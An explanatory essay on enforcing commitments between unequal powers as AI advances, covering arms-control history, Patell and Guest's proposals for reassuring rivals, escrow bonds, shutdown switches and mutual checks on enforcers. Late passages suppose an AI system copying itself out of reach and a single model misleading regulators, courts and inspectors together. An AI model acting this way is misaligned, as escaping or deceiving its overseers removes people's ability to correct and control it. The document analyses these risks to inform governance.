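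The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which makes it weaker evidence for unequal parties. The American withdrawal is more relevant, because by then Russia was much the weaker of the two and could do little about it. The treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States gave notice in December 2001. It followed the rules for leaving, but the limits on missile defence ended after a change in power had made them less useful to one side.

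Arms control has also relied on inspectors who belong to neither party. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of its plutonium. When North Korea refused a further inspection, the agency's board referred the matter to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but the states behind them could not agree on a response that would have stopped the programme with consequences they were willing to accept. Such a referral would achieve even less against one of the Council's five permanent members, since each can veto action against itself.

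### How a state with superior AI could reassure others

Rivals of a state that is about to become far stronger may attack it first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what the United States could do about this if it seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage from AI. They argue that a policy of "restraint", meaning not threatening other countries' survival even when that would be easy, would serve American interests by making a preventive war less likely.

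They identify two obstacles. The first is a power shift. A penalty that deters the United States today may mean little to it if AI makes the country much richer and stronger. The second, which they call a type shift, is a change in intentions. A new president may not share the old one's aims, and the same president may become more aggressive as domination becomes possible. A rival could therefore be certain that the country's intentions are good today and still fear that they will change.

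Some common ways of showing good faith fail for the first reason. Suppose the United States would gain 20 by avoiding a preventive war, and an aggressive American government would gain another 80 afterwards by crushing its rivals. A restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 to prove its intentions, for example by scrapping weapons. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 100 to look restrained, so rivals can't use the sacrifice to tell the two apart. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about losses that a government commits itself to bear later, as long as it has to bear them whatever it does.

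A penalty that depends on conduct works better. If the United States would lose more than 80 by crushing its rivals, even an aggressive government would hold back. Breaking a public promise would damage its reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might have no way left to retaliate. Patell and Guest consider it more promising to place assets in escrow as a bond. Setting aside enough would be difficult, because the assets would have to be worth more than 80 to a country that had just become far richer.

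The United States could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might build AI systems that lacked the most threatening abilities, or that refused to use them against other countries regardless of who gave the order. Nobody yet knows how to make systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the United States had no secret systems, which might mean tracking much of the country's computing power. A system without dangerous abilities could still help with research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee that passed from each system to the next might entrench bad principles as well as good ones.

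For the near future, they propose combining several weaker measures: sustained diplomacy, published specifications that instruct AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, limits built into chips, and changes to the institutions that would control the technology. They don't expect any one of these to be enough. Regular diplomacy at least helps when intentions change, because each meeting gives the other side newer evidence of them.

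Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure that they are in danger. Suppose a rival would attack only if it put its chance of being crushed above 10 per cent. If it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, and saw a 40 per cent chance that the United States would abuse it, the United States would have to reduce that 40 per cent to 10. But suppose the rival sees only a 30 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would achieve it if it is, and the same 40 per cent chance of abuse. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent, so the rival already has no reason to attack, and modest reassurance might be enough to keep it from changing its mind. Restraints might also not need to be permanent if rivals expect to catch up.

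A state that reassures others by letting them punish it also lets them threaten it, and the stronger the reassurance, the greater the threat they can make. Suppose the United States places assets worth 100 in escrow, and the custodians threaten to declare a breach unless it makes a trade concession worth 30. It does better to give in if it thinks they are more than 30 per cent likely to carry out the threat. A shared off-switch for its data centres would expose it to the same kind of threat, and the more its economy depended on AI, the more others could extract by threatening to use the switch.

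A strong state can reduce this risk by choosing custodians who gain nothing from a forfeit, requiring several of them to agree, and limiting the penalty to events that an inspector can confirm. Each safeguard also makes legitimate enforcement slower or less certain. The strong state will want the penalty to be hard to trigger because it fears coercion, while the weaker state will want it to be easy because it fears the strong one. They will therefore have to bargain over what triggers the penalty as well as over the promise itself.

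### Who restrains the enforcer

Anyone who can punish the stronger party can also abuse that power. A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop the model of a company that has criticised it. A custodian can keep a bond that the depositor has not forfeited, and an international body with its own off-switch can favour its largest members. If another body has to restrain the enforcer, the same problem arises with that body, and with any body set up to restrain it.

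In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to bring advanced AI under their control because they have always done so with technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. He takes the security risks seriously but fears that blind trust in the state would leave the technology with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, who could then entrench themselves. He favours safeguards that distribute some of the power.

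Weak enforcers raise the opposite worry, that the party they watch may come to control them. Rif Saurous of the auditing organisation METR told California's Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's advisers suggest that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose.

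An experiment in India supports that last idea. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits in the state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check their work by repeating some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of assignment alone.

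The best way to avoid an endless chain of enforcers is to have them restrain one another. England after 1688 worked roughly this way. Parliament could withhold money from the Crown, the Crown still ran the government, and judges whom neither could easily dismiss settled disputes. North and Weingast argue that this is why Parliament did not begin to behave as the king had. The arrangement did not need a trustworthy final enforcer, as long as the others had both the means and a reason to resist whichever one overstepped.

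They must also expect one another to resist. Suppose a minister abuses a shutdown power, and it takes both a court and the legislature to stop him. Each loses 1 by resisting and 3 if the abuse succeeds, so resisting alone means losing 4. Each therefore does better by resisting only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will too. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Weingast, 1997) argues that a constitution helps by stating in advance what counts as an abuse, so that everyone who might resist can recognise the same moment to act. For a shutdown power, a plain rule such as "no stop may last more than seven days without a court's approval" would do this better than a ban on "unreasonable" orders.

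Mutual checks usually slow decisions, which is dangerous when an AI system could copy itself elsewhere within an hour. The remedy is to let one body order a short stop immediately and require others to approve a longer one. California's recommendations and the AI Kill Switch Act both let an order take effect before any review, though the Act sets no expiry date for an order. A mistaken three-day stop would cost a developer earning $10 billion a year from the system about $82 million in revenue. The government could compensate the developer for that loss, but nobody may be able to recall an escaped copy.

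Separate enforcement bodies, like holders of joint keys, protect against abuse only while they remain independent of each other. A legislature and a court controlled by the same party may both ignore a violation. An agreement between states would need some enforcers that the strongest state does not pay, host or protect.

A further danger with AI systems is that the subject may become stronger than all the enforcers combined or may keep them from acting together. It would not need force to do this. If the regulator, the court and the inspectors all use the same developer's model to analyse the evidence, that model could mislead all of them at once.
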